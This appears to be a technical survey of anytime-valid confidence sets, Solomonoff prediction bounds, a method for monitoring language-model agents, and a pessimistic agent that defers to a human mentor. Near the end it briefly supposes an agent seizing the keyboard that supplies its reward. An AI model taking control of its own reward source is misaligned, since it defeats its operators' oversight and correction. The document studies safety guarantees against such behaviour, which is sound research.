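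For a finite class, another remedy is to keep comparing with the best-fitting rival but require a larger ratio. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, the ratio would have to reach 20,000 instead of 20. Kirschner and colleagues show that the equal-weight mixture never does worse than this remedy. The mixture's likelihood is at least a thousandth of the best-fitting rival's, so when the rival's likelihood exceeds that of the hypothesis being tested by a factor of 20,000, the mixture's exceeds it by a factor of at least 20.

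The mixture can require a lot of computation when there are many hypotheses. Kirschner and colleagues show that a lower bound can replace it. A smaller right-hand side makes the condition easier to meet, so the set can only grow and the guarantee still holds.

### E-values and test martingales

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. By Markov's inequality, a true hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of producing an e-value of 20 or more. *Anytime-valid simulation-based hypothesis testing* (Forré and Brenner, 2026) shows how to accumulate this evidence over time. The tester starts with 1 and multiplies by a new e-value after each observation. The method for computing each e-value can depend on earlier observations, as long as the e-value's expected value given those observations is still at most 1 if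 the hypothesis is true. The running product is then a supermartingale under the hypothesis, and statisticians call it a test martingale (strictly, a test supermartingale when the expected values can be below 1).

If a hypothesis h generates z, the ratio m(z | past) / h(z | past) has an expected value of at most 1, so it is an e-value for h. The product of these ratios over the data so far is the mixture's likelihood divided by h's, which equals h's prior weight divided by its posterior weight. This product is a test martingale for h, and the ratio set contains every hypothesis whose test martingale is currently at most 1/δ.

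In the button example, the mixture initially assigns a probability of 0.099 to a press starting a fire, and Dud assigns 0.01. If the first press starts a fire, the e-value against Dud is 0.099/0.01 = 9.9, which is not enough to discard Dud at δ = 0.05. If a second press also starts a fire, the e-value rises to about 811 and Dud leaves the set.

The ratio set tests every hypothesis in the class without correcting for the number of tests. Running many tests usually requires a correction because each one is another chance of a false alarm. Here only one hypothesis is true, so only one test can raise a false alarm by rejecting it.

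The analyst can also look at the data as often as she likes, because Ville's inequality bounds the chance that the product ever exceeds 20. Forré and Brenner note that classical tests generally don't allow stopping early or continuing past the planned sample size. With a test martingale, if the product is 15 when the money runs out, she can raise more and continue multiplying from 15.

### Poor priors and missing truths

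A poor choice of prior makes the set larger without making it less likely to contain the truth. In the urn example, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas find that a prior peaked at the right number gives the narrowest set, while a prior with almost no weight there gives a wider set that is still valid. They suggest a uniform prior for anyone with no idea of the answer.

A poor prior sometimes delays the removal of a false hypothesis only modestly. Suppose the truth is a fair coin and the only rival is a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. We can estimate how long the rival stays in the set by dividing the evidence needed to remove it by the average evidence per toss, which is about 0.02 on the logarithmic scale. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of 0.5 on the truth, the rival leaves after about 180 tosses on average. This rises to about 257 tosses if the truth's prior weight is 0.1, and about 820 if it is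 one in a million. Cutting the weight by a factor of 500,000 multiplies the wait by less than five because the wait depends on the weight's logarithm. But this estimate applies only if evidence keeps arriving. If nobody presses the red button, Dud never leaves the set under any prior.

The ratio set does not show when the learner's class leaves out the truth. It is never empty, because prior and posterior weights both sum to 1, so at least one hypothesis has a posterior weight no lower than its prior weight. In the earlier example, the learner's class contains only two biased coins, 0.6 and 0.4 towards heads, but the real coin is fair. With equal prior weights and δ = 0.05, the 0.4 coin leaves the set when heads are ten ahead, and the 0.6 coin leaves when tails are ten ahead. Each returns when the lead falls below ten, so the set always contains at least one wrong coin.

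A stricter rule permanently excludes any hypothesis that leaves the set. This keeps the same guarantee, as Waudby-Smith and Ramdas observe in the urn example, because the guarantee already limits the chance that the true hypothesis ever leaves. In the coin example, the stricter rule is certain to empty the set eventually, since with a fair coin heads will lead by ten at some point and tails will lead by ten at another. If the class contained the truth, the set would have at most a 5% chance of ever becoming empty, so an empty set is good evidence that the class doesn't contain the truth.

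The likelihood form of the rule can cover a hypothesis that the learner gave no prior weight. The proof requires m to be a probability distribution fixed in advance, but m need not include the true hypothesis. If the coin is in fact fair, someone can propose that hypothesis later and compare its likelihood with that of the two-coin mixture, and with probability at least 95% it will always pass.

### Monitoring AI agents

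*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses test martingales to stop language-model agents whose current run is likely to fail. An agent works through a task in steps, such as writing code or calling a tool, and a separate model, the verifier, scores each step. These scores come with no guarantee about how often acting on them would stop a run that would have succeeded.

E-valuator tests the hypothesis that the current run will succeed. After each step, it estimates how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and divides this by how likely they would be in a successful one. If both probabilities were known exactly, this ratio would be a test martingale, and stopping the agent when the ratio passed 20 would halt at most 5% of successful runs. The scores within a run may depend on one another in any way.

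The probabilities are unknown in practice, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with simple classifiers trained on past runs labelled as successes or failures. An estimated ratio may not be a martingale, so they don't rely on Ville's inequality for the final guarantee. Instead, they take a separate batch of successful runs, record the highest value the ratio reaches in each, and set the stopping threshold from those peaks. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, they need at least 59 runs in this batch, and the runs must be independent draws from the same distribution as future successful runs.

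Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method with three agents on six datasets. They report that it was better at controlling false alarms and catching failing runs than the alternatives they tried, including thresholds on the raw verifier scores. On one dataset, stopping runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens (the units of text a language model processes).

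The guarantee limits how often the verifier's scores lead to a false alarm, but not how many failing runs go unnoticed. The two hypotheses describe patterns of scores, so neither predicts what an agent's action would do to the world.

Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, examine a method that asks a language model the same question repeatedly until one answer has a convincing lead. They choose a candidate answer from a pilot sample, then bet that further samples will match it. If half the current wealth is staked each time at even odds, each match multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each mismatch halves it. If the model gives the candidate answer at most half the time, the wealth is a supermartingale. A run of eight matches would multiply it by more than 20, which would be evidence that the model gives that answer more than half the time, although the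 answer could still be wrong.

The result applies only to the hypothesis being tested. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On average across the problems, the model gave the candidate answer less than half the time. Even so, the test passed its threshold on 24% of individual problems, which would be far too many for a nominal error rate of 5% if each test were about the model's average behaviour. But the model may favour one answer on some problems and give scattered answers on others. Repeated samples on one problem reveal which kind it is, so the probability of another match, given the matches so far, can rise well above the average. The bets are then not fair under the hypothesis about the average, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply to it. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe correct this by treating each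 problem as a single observation, and the corrected test never passed its threshold on the AIME data.

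## Solomonoff's mixture and what it guarantees about prediction

Every guarantee so far requires the learner to give the true hypothesis some prior weight. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a prior that makes this requirement easy to accept, because it gives weight to every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more weight to those with shorter programs. Rathmanner and Hutter argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that this prior solves the problem of formalising how to learn from experience. With this prior, the mixture's total forecasting error over all time has a finite bound, but its forecast for an untried action can still be badly wrong.

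### A prior over programs

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program. If we feed it a program and an endless supply of fair coin tosses, it prints a sequence of symbols. A short program that copies the tosses to the output behaves like a fair coin, and a much longer one could simulate the weather. Each program defines a hypothesis, namely the distribution of its output. The Kolmogorov complexity of a hypothesis h, written K(h), is the length in bits of its shortest program, and its prior weight is roughly

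w(h) ≈ 2^(−K(h))

These weights sum to at most 1 as long as no program is the beginning of another. If a coin toss decides each bit, the probability of producing a particular 100-bit program is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. No sequence of tosses can produce two different programs, so the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1. Solomonoff's mixture is the mixture m with this prior.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives an example in Python. A two-line program prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then only ones needs a counter and several more lines. After ten zeros, the mixture would therefore seem to give another zero a higher probability than a one.

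The class includes every weather model and economic simulation that anyone could write, and it puts no limit on how observations depend on one another. Cohen and Hutter consider it innocuous to assume that the class contains the truth. The class excludes some hypotheses, such as a coin whose chance of heads no program can compute, but it contains coins whose chances are as close to that one as we like. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, note that forecasts remain good if the class contains a hypothesis close enough to the truth. The floor on the truth's posterior weight requires the class to contain the truth itself, as the example of the two biased coins showed.

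### Programs that fall silent

Some programs print a few symbols and then compute forever without printing anything else. Alan Turing's result on the halting problem implies that no general method can identify them all, so the class has to include them. After such a program prints its last symbol, its probabilities for the next symbol sum to less than 1. A hypothesis whose next-symbol probabilities can sum to less than 1 is called a semimeasure.

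The same obstacle makes Solomonoff's mixture uncomputable. To find the probability of the record "wet, wet, dry", we would have to run every program on every possible sequence of coin tosses and add up the weight of the cases that print the record. The total only grows, so at each stage it is an underestimate. But a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may print the record on the next one, so we never know how much is missing. Mathematicians call a quantity lower semicomputable if a program can approach it from below. Strictly, Solomonoff's class consists of all lower semicomputable semimeasures.

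The floor on the truth's weight still holds despite the leaks. Its proof requires that the mixture's forecasts for the observations possible under the truth sum to at most 1, and leaks only make that sum smaller. Suppose the truth prints 1s forever and has weight 0.1, and the only rival prints a single 1 and then stops. After the first symbol, W, the reciprocal of the truth's weight, is still 10. The mixture then gives probability 0.1 to a second 1, and the remaining 0.9 leaks away. When the second 1 arrives, W drops to 1.

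Poland and Hutter prove the inequality directly for semimeasures. Like Fowlie, they sum the probabilities of the records on which a threshold is first crossed. The chance that a rival ever gives the data at least c times the probability that the truth gives them is at most 1/c. The mixture is a semimeasure, so the same bound applies to it. Only the true hypothesis must have next-symbol probabilities that always sum to one, because the data never stop.

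Neth points out that a forecaster whose probabilities sum to less than 1 can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. One remedy is to divide the forecasts at each step by their sum. This never lowers the probability that the mixture gives to a record, so every lower bound on that probability still holds.

### From dominance to a bound on error

By dominance, the mixture gives every history at least p₀ times the probability that the true hypothesis h* gives it. Dividing and taking logarithms gives

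ln [h*(z₁, …, zₜ) / m(z₁, …, zₜ)] ≤ ln(1/p₀)

Each of the two probabilities is a product of one-step forecasts, so the logarithm on the left is a sum with one term per observation:

ln [h*(z₁) / m(z₁)] + ln [h*(z₂ | z₁) / m(z₂ | z₁)] + …

The expected value of each term under the truth, given the past, is the relative entropy (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true forecast and the mixture's forecast. The total expected error, measured this way, is therefore at most ln(1/p₀), however long the learner watches. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

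According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for squared differences between forecasts 14 years after he proposed the prior. Poland and Hutter derive from such a bound that the expected number of forecasts off by more than ε is at most ln(1/p₀)/ε². For a deterministic sequence, *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that the probabilities the mixture gives to wrong next symbols add up, over all time, to at most 0.69 times the length in bits of the shortest program for the sequence.

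By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the true probability to the mixture's also equals pₜ/p₀, so dominance is equivalent to pₜ never exceeding 1. Taking logarithms and averaging over the histories that the truth generates shows that, when no programs leak, the total expected error up to time t equals the expected rise in the logarithm of the truth's weight. The mixture's forecasts can be wrong only when the observations would, on average, raise that weight. The weight can grow by a factor of at most 1/p₀, and the error bound is the logarithm of that factor. Ville's inequality limits how likely the weight is to fall by a large factor.

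In the button example, the true hypothesis, Fire, has weight 0.1, so the total error is at most ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The error is zero on days when nobody presses the button. The forecast for the first press has an expected error of 1.77 nats, about three quarters of the bound, because the mixture assigns probability 0.099 to a fire when the true probability is 0.9.

Suppose the shortest program for the true hypothesis has 100 bits, so that p₀ is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. A 100-bit program is very short. Neth's two-line Python program for printing zeros has 21 characters, or 168 bits at eight bits each. The mixture's total expected error is at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats. On average, at most about 6,900 of its forecasts over an infinite future will be off by more than 0.1, which is a strong result for a learner that started with every computable hypothesis. But the floor on the truth's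 weight at δ = 0.01 is only 0.01 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³³, because the floor depends on p₀ itself rather than on its logarithm, as the error bound does.

### Committing to a single hypothesis

Since the mixture is hard to compute, many methods use only the most probable hypothesis. Poland and Hutter observe that training a neural network with a penalty for complexity is roughly such a method, because it finds one good model and forecasts with that model alone. For methods that use only the most probable hypothesis, they prove bounds on the total squared error that are proportional to 1/p₀. The constant is 21 if the forecaster picks one hypothesis at each step and uses its forecast without adjustment.

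Their example shows why the bound cannot be much lower. Take 1,000 hypotheses with equal weights. The true one predicts ones forever. Each rival predicts ones until its own switching point, which may be the first step, and zeros from then on. At each of the first 999 steps, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a zero. A forecaster that compares only the best hypothesis for each symbol gives each symbol probability one half, because the two hypotheses have equal weight. Its squared error is 0.5 at each of these steps, or about 500 in total. The mixture's probabilities also depend on how many hypotheses predict each symbol. When 500 survive, it gives the zero a probability of 1/500, and its squared errors over all steps add up to about 1.3.

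| Length of the true program | Error bound for the mixture | Order of the bound for one hypothesis | Floor on the truth's weight at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.9 | 10³ | 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 bits | 69 | 10³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻³³ |
| 1,000 bits | 693 | 10³⁰¹ | 9 × 10⁻³⁰⁴ |

*On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* confirms that the bound for a single hypothesis is sharp in general. How much this matters in practice depends on when the errors occur. Poland and Hutter also construct a class of coins only, in which the total error again grows in proportion to 1/p₀. The error at each step shrinks quickly at first, and the total is spread over an enormous number of tosses, which they consider tolerable. In the example with the switching points, by contrast, the errors stay large until the last rival hypothesis is eliminated.

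A close approximation to the mixture can have the same weakness. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose relative entropy from the mixture, over whole sequences, is at most a small number η. Their motivation is that training a large language model on text from many sources brings it closer to a Bayesian mixture of those sources but never makes it match the mixture exactly. They prove that the predictor's error under a given true hypothesis can exceed the mixture's by an amount of order η/p₀. If the true hypothesis has prior weight p₀ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and η is one millionth, η/p₀ is about 10²⁴.

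Their proof uses an opening stretch of data that is certain under the truth but very improbable under the mixture. They alter the predictor so that, after this opening, it treats the next N symbols as coin flips. If the mixture gives the opening probability q, the alteration costs at most q × N bits of relative entropy, which can be tiny even when N is huge. Under the truth, though, the opening is certain to occur and every one of the N forecasts is bad. (Li and Teng used AI tools to develop and draft their proofs, and report that they checked and revised them.)

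If the true hypothesis is instead drawn at random from the prior, the average extra error is only of order η. So a predictor can score well on average over many tasks but do very badly on a rare one. Li and Teng suggest giving important rare tasks a larger share λ of the training data. The bound on the average extra error over those tasks then depends on λ, not on how rare they were originally.

### Merging without identifying the truth

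David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that forecasts of the entire future can also converge. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* presents their theorem as an answer to whether two people with different priors will eventually agree if they watch the same data. In our case, one person knows the true hypothesis and the other uses the mixture. The theorem requires absolute continuity, which here means that any event with positive probability under the truth also has positive probability under the mixture. Dominance guarantees this, because the mixture gives each event at least p₀ times its true probability.

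*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states that the total variation distance tends to zero with probability 1 under the true distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The event may depend on the whole infinite future, so the theorem covers more than the next observation, but it gives no rate of convergence.

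*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this kind of convergence. The learner whose hypotheses are two biased coins does not meet this condition when the real coin is fair. Under the true distribution, half of all tosses will be heads in the long run with probability one, but the mixture gives that event probability zero. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes the condition as natural for a Bayesian but restrictive when neither forecaster has to believe the other.

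The mixture's predictions can merge with the true ones even if the true hypothesis never holds most of the posterior weight. In an example from Poland and Hutter, the true hypothesis prints zeros forever and has prior weight 1/8. The rival, with weight 7/8, gives a one probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third, and so on. Under the rival, the chance of never seeing a one is about 0.29, so as the zeros accumulate, the true hypothesis's weight rises from 0.125 toward a limit of about 0.33. The rival always has more weight, but by the twentieth step it gives a one a probability of less than one in a million. The total error is ln(0.33/0.125), or about 0.97 nats, against a bound of ln 8, or about 2.08 nats.

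Cohen and Hutter describe how, in general, each hypothesis either merges with the truth or loses its posterior weight in the limit. They use this to show that all the hypotheses their pessimistic agent consults eventually merge with the truth. But as with Fire and Dud, this merging applies only to the future that the agent's own policy produces.

### The choice of programming language

A program's length depends on the language. We can run a program from one language in another by putting a compiler in front of it, which adds the compiler's length to the program's. If the compilers in both directions take at most c bits, the choice of language changes the truth's prior weight by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. The factor 2ᶜ doesn't depend on the hypothesis or the amount of data, but it can be very large. If the compiler takes 100 bits, a truth with a 100-bit program in one language may need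 200 bits in the other. The error bound then rises from 69 to 139 nats, and the floor at δ = 0.01 falls from 8 × 10⁻³³ to 6 × 10⁻⁶³.

Neth describes a machine on which ten zeros followed by ones is a simpler sequence than zeros forever. A learner that uses this machine may expect a one after ten zeros, and nothing in Solomonoff's framework counts against the choice of machine. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which bounds the errors of a learner that imitates a demonstrator, likewise finds no clear criterion for choosing a language.

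The usual defence is that the choice of language stops mattering with enough data. Every language's mixture dominates every other's up to a constant, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem their forecasts merge. The usual answer to the complaint that the mixture is uncomputable is that people can use computable approximations. Neth argues that this answer conflicts with the defence, because two computable approximations do not always converge to each other. The forecasts people can calculate may therefore keep depending on the language, even as data accumulates.

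Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting the class to programs that run in time proportional to the length of their input, which makes their imitator computable. But realizability then becomes a substantial assumption again, since the true hypothesis might take longer to compute.

Eventual agreement between languages does little to help a guardrail. If nobody presses the red button, the odds between Fire and Dud stay at their prior value, which depends on the choice of language.

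### One confident error about an untried action

Poland and Hutter stress that a decision-maker needs accurate probabilities for every observation that could have come next, not only the one that did. The error bound covers all of these because relative entropy compares the two forecasts over every possible next observation. But the bound does not cover actions the agent didn't take, because a forecast of an action's consequences counts toward the total error only if the agent takes that action.

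Suppose that a 100-bit truth gives a fire probability 0.9 after a press, and that the mixture gives it 10⁻²⁰. The agent has left the button alone for a million days, and the mixture has forecast the gauge perfectly. A guardrail with C = 0.05 then lets the agent press. The expected error of this one forecast is

0.9 × ln(0.9/10⁻²⁰) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/1) ≈ 41 nats

This is well within the 69 nats that the bound allows, since the million accurate forecasts added nothing to the total. In general, the expected total future error is at most ln(1/pₜ), which approaches zero only as the true hypothesis's posterior weight pₜ approaches 1.

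The bound also doesn't account for how much harm each error does. Poland and Hutter consider a forecaster who loses between 0 and 1 on each prediction. They show that if someone who knew the truth would lose nothing, a forecaster using the mixture loses at most twice the error bound in total, or about 139 for the 100-bit truth. That is an excellent record if each loss is an umbrella carried on a dry day, but far too many losses if each is a fatal fire.

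Dominance gives some protection against an untried action because, after t observations, the mixture's estimate of harm from any action is at least pₜ times the true probability. If the truth's weight pₜ is 0.1, a guardrail can keep the true probability of harm at or below 0.05 by allowing only actions whose mixture estimate is at most 0.005. For a 100-bit truth, the learner can rely only on the floor of 8 × 10⁻³³ for that weight, so the limit on the estimate falls to 4 × 10⁻³⁴. The guardrail would then reject any action that is certain to cause harm under some hypothesis whose program is up to ten bits longer than the true one, unless the data had lowered that hypothesis's weight.

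## A pessimistic agent that avoids unprecedented events

A guardrail that averages over hypotheses can let a dangerous action through when the true hypothesis has little weight. Cohen and Hutter instead design an agent that judges each plan by the worst result that any sufficiently probable hypothesis predicts. The agent hands control to a mentor when every plan looks worthless. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers can't define the events they fear.

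### The worst case among the top hypotheses

At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Hypotheses now predict rewards as well as observations. The value of a policy π under a hypothesis h is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less:

V(π, h) = (1 − γ) × E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …]

Value is the discounted sum of rewards multiplied by 1 − γ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so a steady reward of 0.6 has value 0.6. The agent chooses its policy in three steps.

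1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight.
2. Starting from the top, it adds hypotheses to the plausible set until their weights sum to more than a chosen share β.
3. For each policy, it finds the lowest value that any hypothesis in the set assigns. It picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.

That lowest value is the policy's pessimistic value. Raising β brings more hypotheses into the set, which makes the agent more cautious.

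In the button example, suppose that pulling levers earns 0.6 a day. After a press, the machine earns 0.9 a day from then on if no fire starts, and 0.1 a day if one does. Pressing then has value 0.892 under Dud and 0.18 under Fire. Dud has weight 0.9, so with β = 0.85 the plausible set contains only Dud and the agent presses. With β = 0.95 the set also contains Fire, so the pessimistic value of pressing drops to 0.18 and the agent keeps pulling levers.

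### When the agent defers to a mentor

A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it might never discover a better way to use the levers. It might also be unable to act at all, since for every action there may be a plausible account of how it ends badly, as Cohen's later post *safety cases for pessimism* describes. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which this kind of caution, planning for the worst possible return, did more harm than good.

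Their remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor, who may be a person or a policy already known to be safe, to choose the next action. The agent starts with a prior over possible mentor policies and updates it only on the steps when the mentor acts. At every step, the agent decides whether to defer as follows.

1. It draws one hypothesis and one mentor policy at random, each with probability equal to its posterior weight.
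2. It calculates X, the value of following that mentor policy if that hypothesis is true.
3. It calculates Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for example uniformly between 0 and 2, and defers if X is greater than Y + Z.

Suppose Y is 0.6 and the agent draws a pair under which the mentor would earn 0.8. The agent defers to the mentor if Z is below the difference, 0.2, which happens with probability 0.1. If the mentor would earn 1 instead, the probability doubles to 0.2.

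The agent also defers to the mentor whenever Y is 0, which means that for every policy, at least one hypothesis in the set predicts no reward. The mentor's actions then show that some courses of action turn out fine, which removes hypotheses that predicted otherwise.

### Why an unprecedented event looks worthless

Cohen and Hutter define an event E as a set of histories, each ending with an action. E happens when somebody takes an action that completes one of these histories. For example, "somebody presses the red button" is an event. Their main safety theorem, Probably Respecting Precedent, bounds the probability that the agent ever causes E before E has happened in any other way. The proof has five steps.

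1. Take the true hypothesis and make a copy of it. The copy predicts exactly what the truth predicts until E happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever.
2. Suppose the copy's prior weight is c times the truth's, or c × p₀. Until E happens, the two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor. The copy's posterior weight therefore stays at c × pₜ.
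3. The plausible set holds more than β of the posterior weight, so everything outside it holds less than 1 − β. If the copy's weight is at least 1 − β, the copy must be in the set.
4. While the copy is in the set, any policy that causes E immediately has a pessimistic value of 0. If another policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that one. If none does, the agent defers to the mentor.
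5. The agent can therefore be the first to cause E only if c × pₜ has fallen below 1 − β. By the floor on the truth's posterior weight, which holds under any policy, the chance that this ever happens is small:

P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β) / (c × p₀)

The copy doesn't have to be realistic. Even if the red button is harmless, there is a copy of the true hypothesis in which pressing it ends all reward, and pulling the lever never provides evidence against that copy. The true hypothesis doesn't have to be in the plausible set either. Its weight matters because the copy's weight rises and falls with it.

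If the mentor presses the button and a positive reward follows, this refutes the copy and its weight drops to zero. The agent may then press the button itself. But "pressing the button at night" is a separate event with its own copy, which a daytime press does not refute.

### How much pessimism a small failure probability needs

Suppose c and p₀ are both 1/1,000, and the designers will accept a 1% chance of failure. The bound then requires

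1 − β = 0.01 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 10⁻⁸

The copy starts with a weight of one in a million. The probability that the truth loses 99% of its weight is at most 1%, and such a loss would take the copy down to 10⁻⁸. To keep the copy in the set even then, the agent must consult hypotheses until they cover 99.999999% of its belief.

With a prior that favours short programs, c is roughly 2 to the power of minus the number of extra bits needed to describe E, so c = 1/1,000 corresponds to about ten bits. For a truth of 100 bits and an event of 20, the same 1% target needs 1 − β of about 7.5 × 10⁻³⁹. (Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act first, so that the truth's weight can rise before the agent takes over.)

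The 1% chance of failure doesn't grow with the number of events, because the agent fails only if the truth's weight falls too far. If that weight stays above (1 − β)/c, the guarantee holds simultaneously for every event whose copy has at least a fraction c of the truth's weight.

The agent treats harmless events the same way as disasters, even when they are unavoidable. For example, "this is step 1,000" is an event that every available action completes. If the plausible set includes the copy in which rewards end at step 1,000, the agent must call the mentor at that step.

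We can estimate how often the agent has to defer. A standard code for whole numbers uses about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits for n, so the copy for step n has about 1/(n × (log₂ n)²) of the truth's weight. With 1 − β = 10⁻⁸ and the truth's weight still at 1/1,000, the agent has to defer on roughly the first 1,000 steps. If the truth's weight has risen to 0.5, it has to defer on about the first 166,000. On later steps, the copies are too improbable to make the agent defer, so it can act.

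The confidence set built from the ratio of posterior to prior would work much worse here. A copy has the same ratio as the truth until the copy's event happens, so this set would keep every copy as long as it kept the truth. The bound would no longer depend on c or p₀, but the agent would defer at every step, because for every step there is a copy in which rewards end at that step. To ever act alone, an agent has to ignore some hypotheses because they are improbable, which is why c and p₀ appear in Cohen and Hutter's bound.

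### Which events the theorem covers

The proof requires the copy to be in the learner's class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every hypothesis that a program can simulate within chosen limits on time and memory. To simulate the copy, a program simulates the truth and checks at each step whether E has happened, and it must stay within the limits while doing both. If the time limit for simulating t steps is of order t², each check can take time of order t, because t checks then take time of order t² in total. If recognising E takes much longer than that, the copy may be missing from the class, in which case the theorem gives no protection.

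Designers therefore don't have to define disaster, but they need to assume that some fast enough program could recognise one from the history and the latest action. To choose β, they also need a lower bound on c, which in practice means guessing how long that program is. Delayed harm makes both assumptions harder to justify. "An action that will probably cause a catastrophe within ten years" counts as an event at the moment of the action, but a program would have to forecast ten years ahead to recognise it.

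A corollary of the theorem is that, as long as the copy is in the plausible set, causing E cannot raise the agent's pessimistic value, so the agent has no reason to work towards E as a means to something else. Cohen and Hutter give an informal example of an agent that might take control of the source of its own reward. It considers two hypotheses, that the reward measures how satisfied the operators are and that the reward is whatever number somebody types on a particular keyboard. These hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the operators report their satisfaction honestly. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. For a pessimistic agent with both hypotheses in its set, the value of seizing the keyboard is no higher than its value under the first hypothesis, which predicts unhappy operators and therefore a low reward. Cohen and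 Hutter don't claim that this settles the matter, and they demand more rigour of reassuring arguments than of worrying ones.

### What the agent owes to its mentor

Under the theorem, E can happen only if the mentor causes it, so the theorem protects against a catastrophe only if the mentor never causes that catastrophe. This requires less of a human mentor than supervision, which involves recognising dangerous plans made by someone else. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to spot a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even though they would never carry it out by accident.

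A second corollary takes E to be any action that the mentor would never take in the present situation. The mentor cannot cause this event, so as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes such an action approaches zero. "Never" here means with probability exactly zero, so the corollary does not cover an action that the mentor would take once in a billion times. The required β may also be unattainable. A program that recognises such actions has to encode enough of the mentor's policy to identify what the mentor would never do. If that takes 1,000 bits, c is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a useful description of a person would be far longer.

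Cohen and Hutter give an example in which an extremely pessimistic agent does not simply behave like its mentor. The mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. They prove that for any β the agent's long-run share of heads is above one half. With probability 1, an observer who compares a fair coin with one that has a slight enough bias towards heads will therefore become 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would probably never become that sure.

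The theorem applies to the counterexample because "the observer becomes 99% sure" is an event that a program can recognise by counting heads. It implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause this event first. The event is certain to happen, so the two results are consistent only if the mentor usually completes it. The agent's choices bring the record close to the observer's threshold, then the agent defers and the mentor's coin lands heads.

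A surplus of heads is harmless, but in a more dangerous setting, a mentor who would never cause a disaster alone might complete one that the agent's earlier actions had made possible. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) raise a similar concern about their successor to this agent. They call for research into whether mentors can avoid bad events when each mentor takes over after other policies have acted.

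### Matching the mentor in the long run

An agent that always deferred would satisfy the safety theorem but would be no help to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter therefore also prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy eventually comes at least arbitrarily close to that of the mentor's policy, and may exceed it, while the chance that the agent defers at a given step tends to zero. Both results assume that the true hypothesis and the mentor's policy have positive prior weight, and that the real rewards never fall below some positive number. The last condition ensures that the agent's pessimistic value is zero only finitely often.

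The proofs depend on the whole plausible set eventually merging with the truth. This doesn't follow from each hypothesis either merging or losing its weight, because the plausible set keeps changing. In an infinite class, the posterior weight could conceivably keep moving to hypotheses further down the list, none of which would have time to merge.

Cohen and Hutter rule this out by proving that the limits of the posterior weights sum to 1. Some finite group of hypotheses holds all but a tiny share of the prior weight. For the rest to hold a fixed share of the posterior weight again and again, their mixture would have to give the data many times the probability that the truth does, which is unlikely. So a finite group ends up with more than β of the posterior weight, and after some time the agent consults only hypotheses that belong to a finite group and merge with the truth.

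The argument that the agent catches up with the mentor is by contradiction. Suppose the mentor's policy is better by some fixed margin infinitely often. On those occasions the agent's probability of deferring stays above some positive number, so it sees the mentor act often enough to predict the result of one mentor action accurately. If the advantage came from that one step, the agent's own policy would already include it, so the advantage must come from later steps. But the agent keeps deferring and learns to predict the results of two mentor actions, then three, and so on. The advantage would have to come from ever further in the future, where discounting eventually makes it smaller than the fixed margin. With γ = 0.9, for example, everything more than 50 steps ahead contributes at most 0.005 to the value.

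It is less clear whether the agent becomes much better than a person. Cohen and Hutter argue informally that it would, because people often miss patterns that their observations make 99% likely to be real, and a 99% pessimistic agent would exploit them. But to meet the 1% failure target in the earlier example, the agent must be 99.999999% pessimistic. It can then rely only on patterns that have less than a one in 100 million chance of being a coincidence, and people probably miss far fewer of those.

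### Traps and finite time

The performance results don't bound how long the agent takes to match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but traps in general environments rule out any general bound on regret, the reward lost compared with a better policy. Suppose an agent must choose one of two doors that lock behind it. In one possible world, the left door leads to a lifetime of high rewards and the right door to none, and in another the rewards are swapped. If nothing before the choice distinguishes the two worlds, no learner can do well in both.

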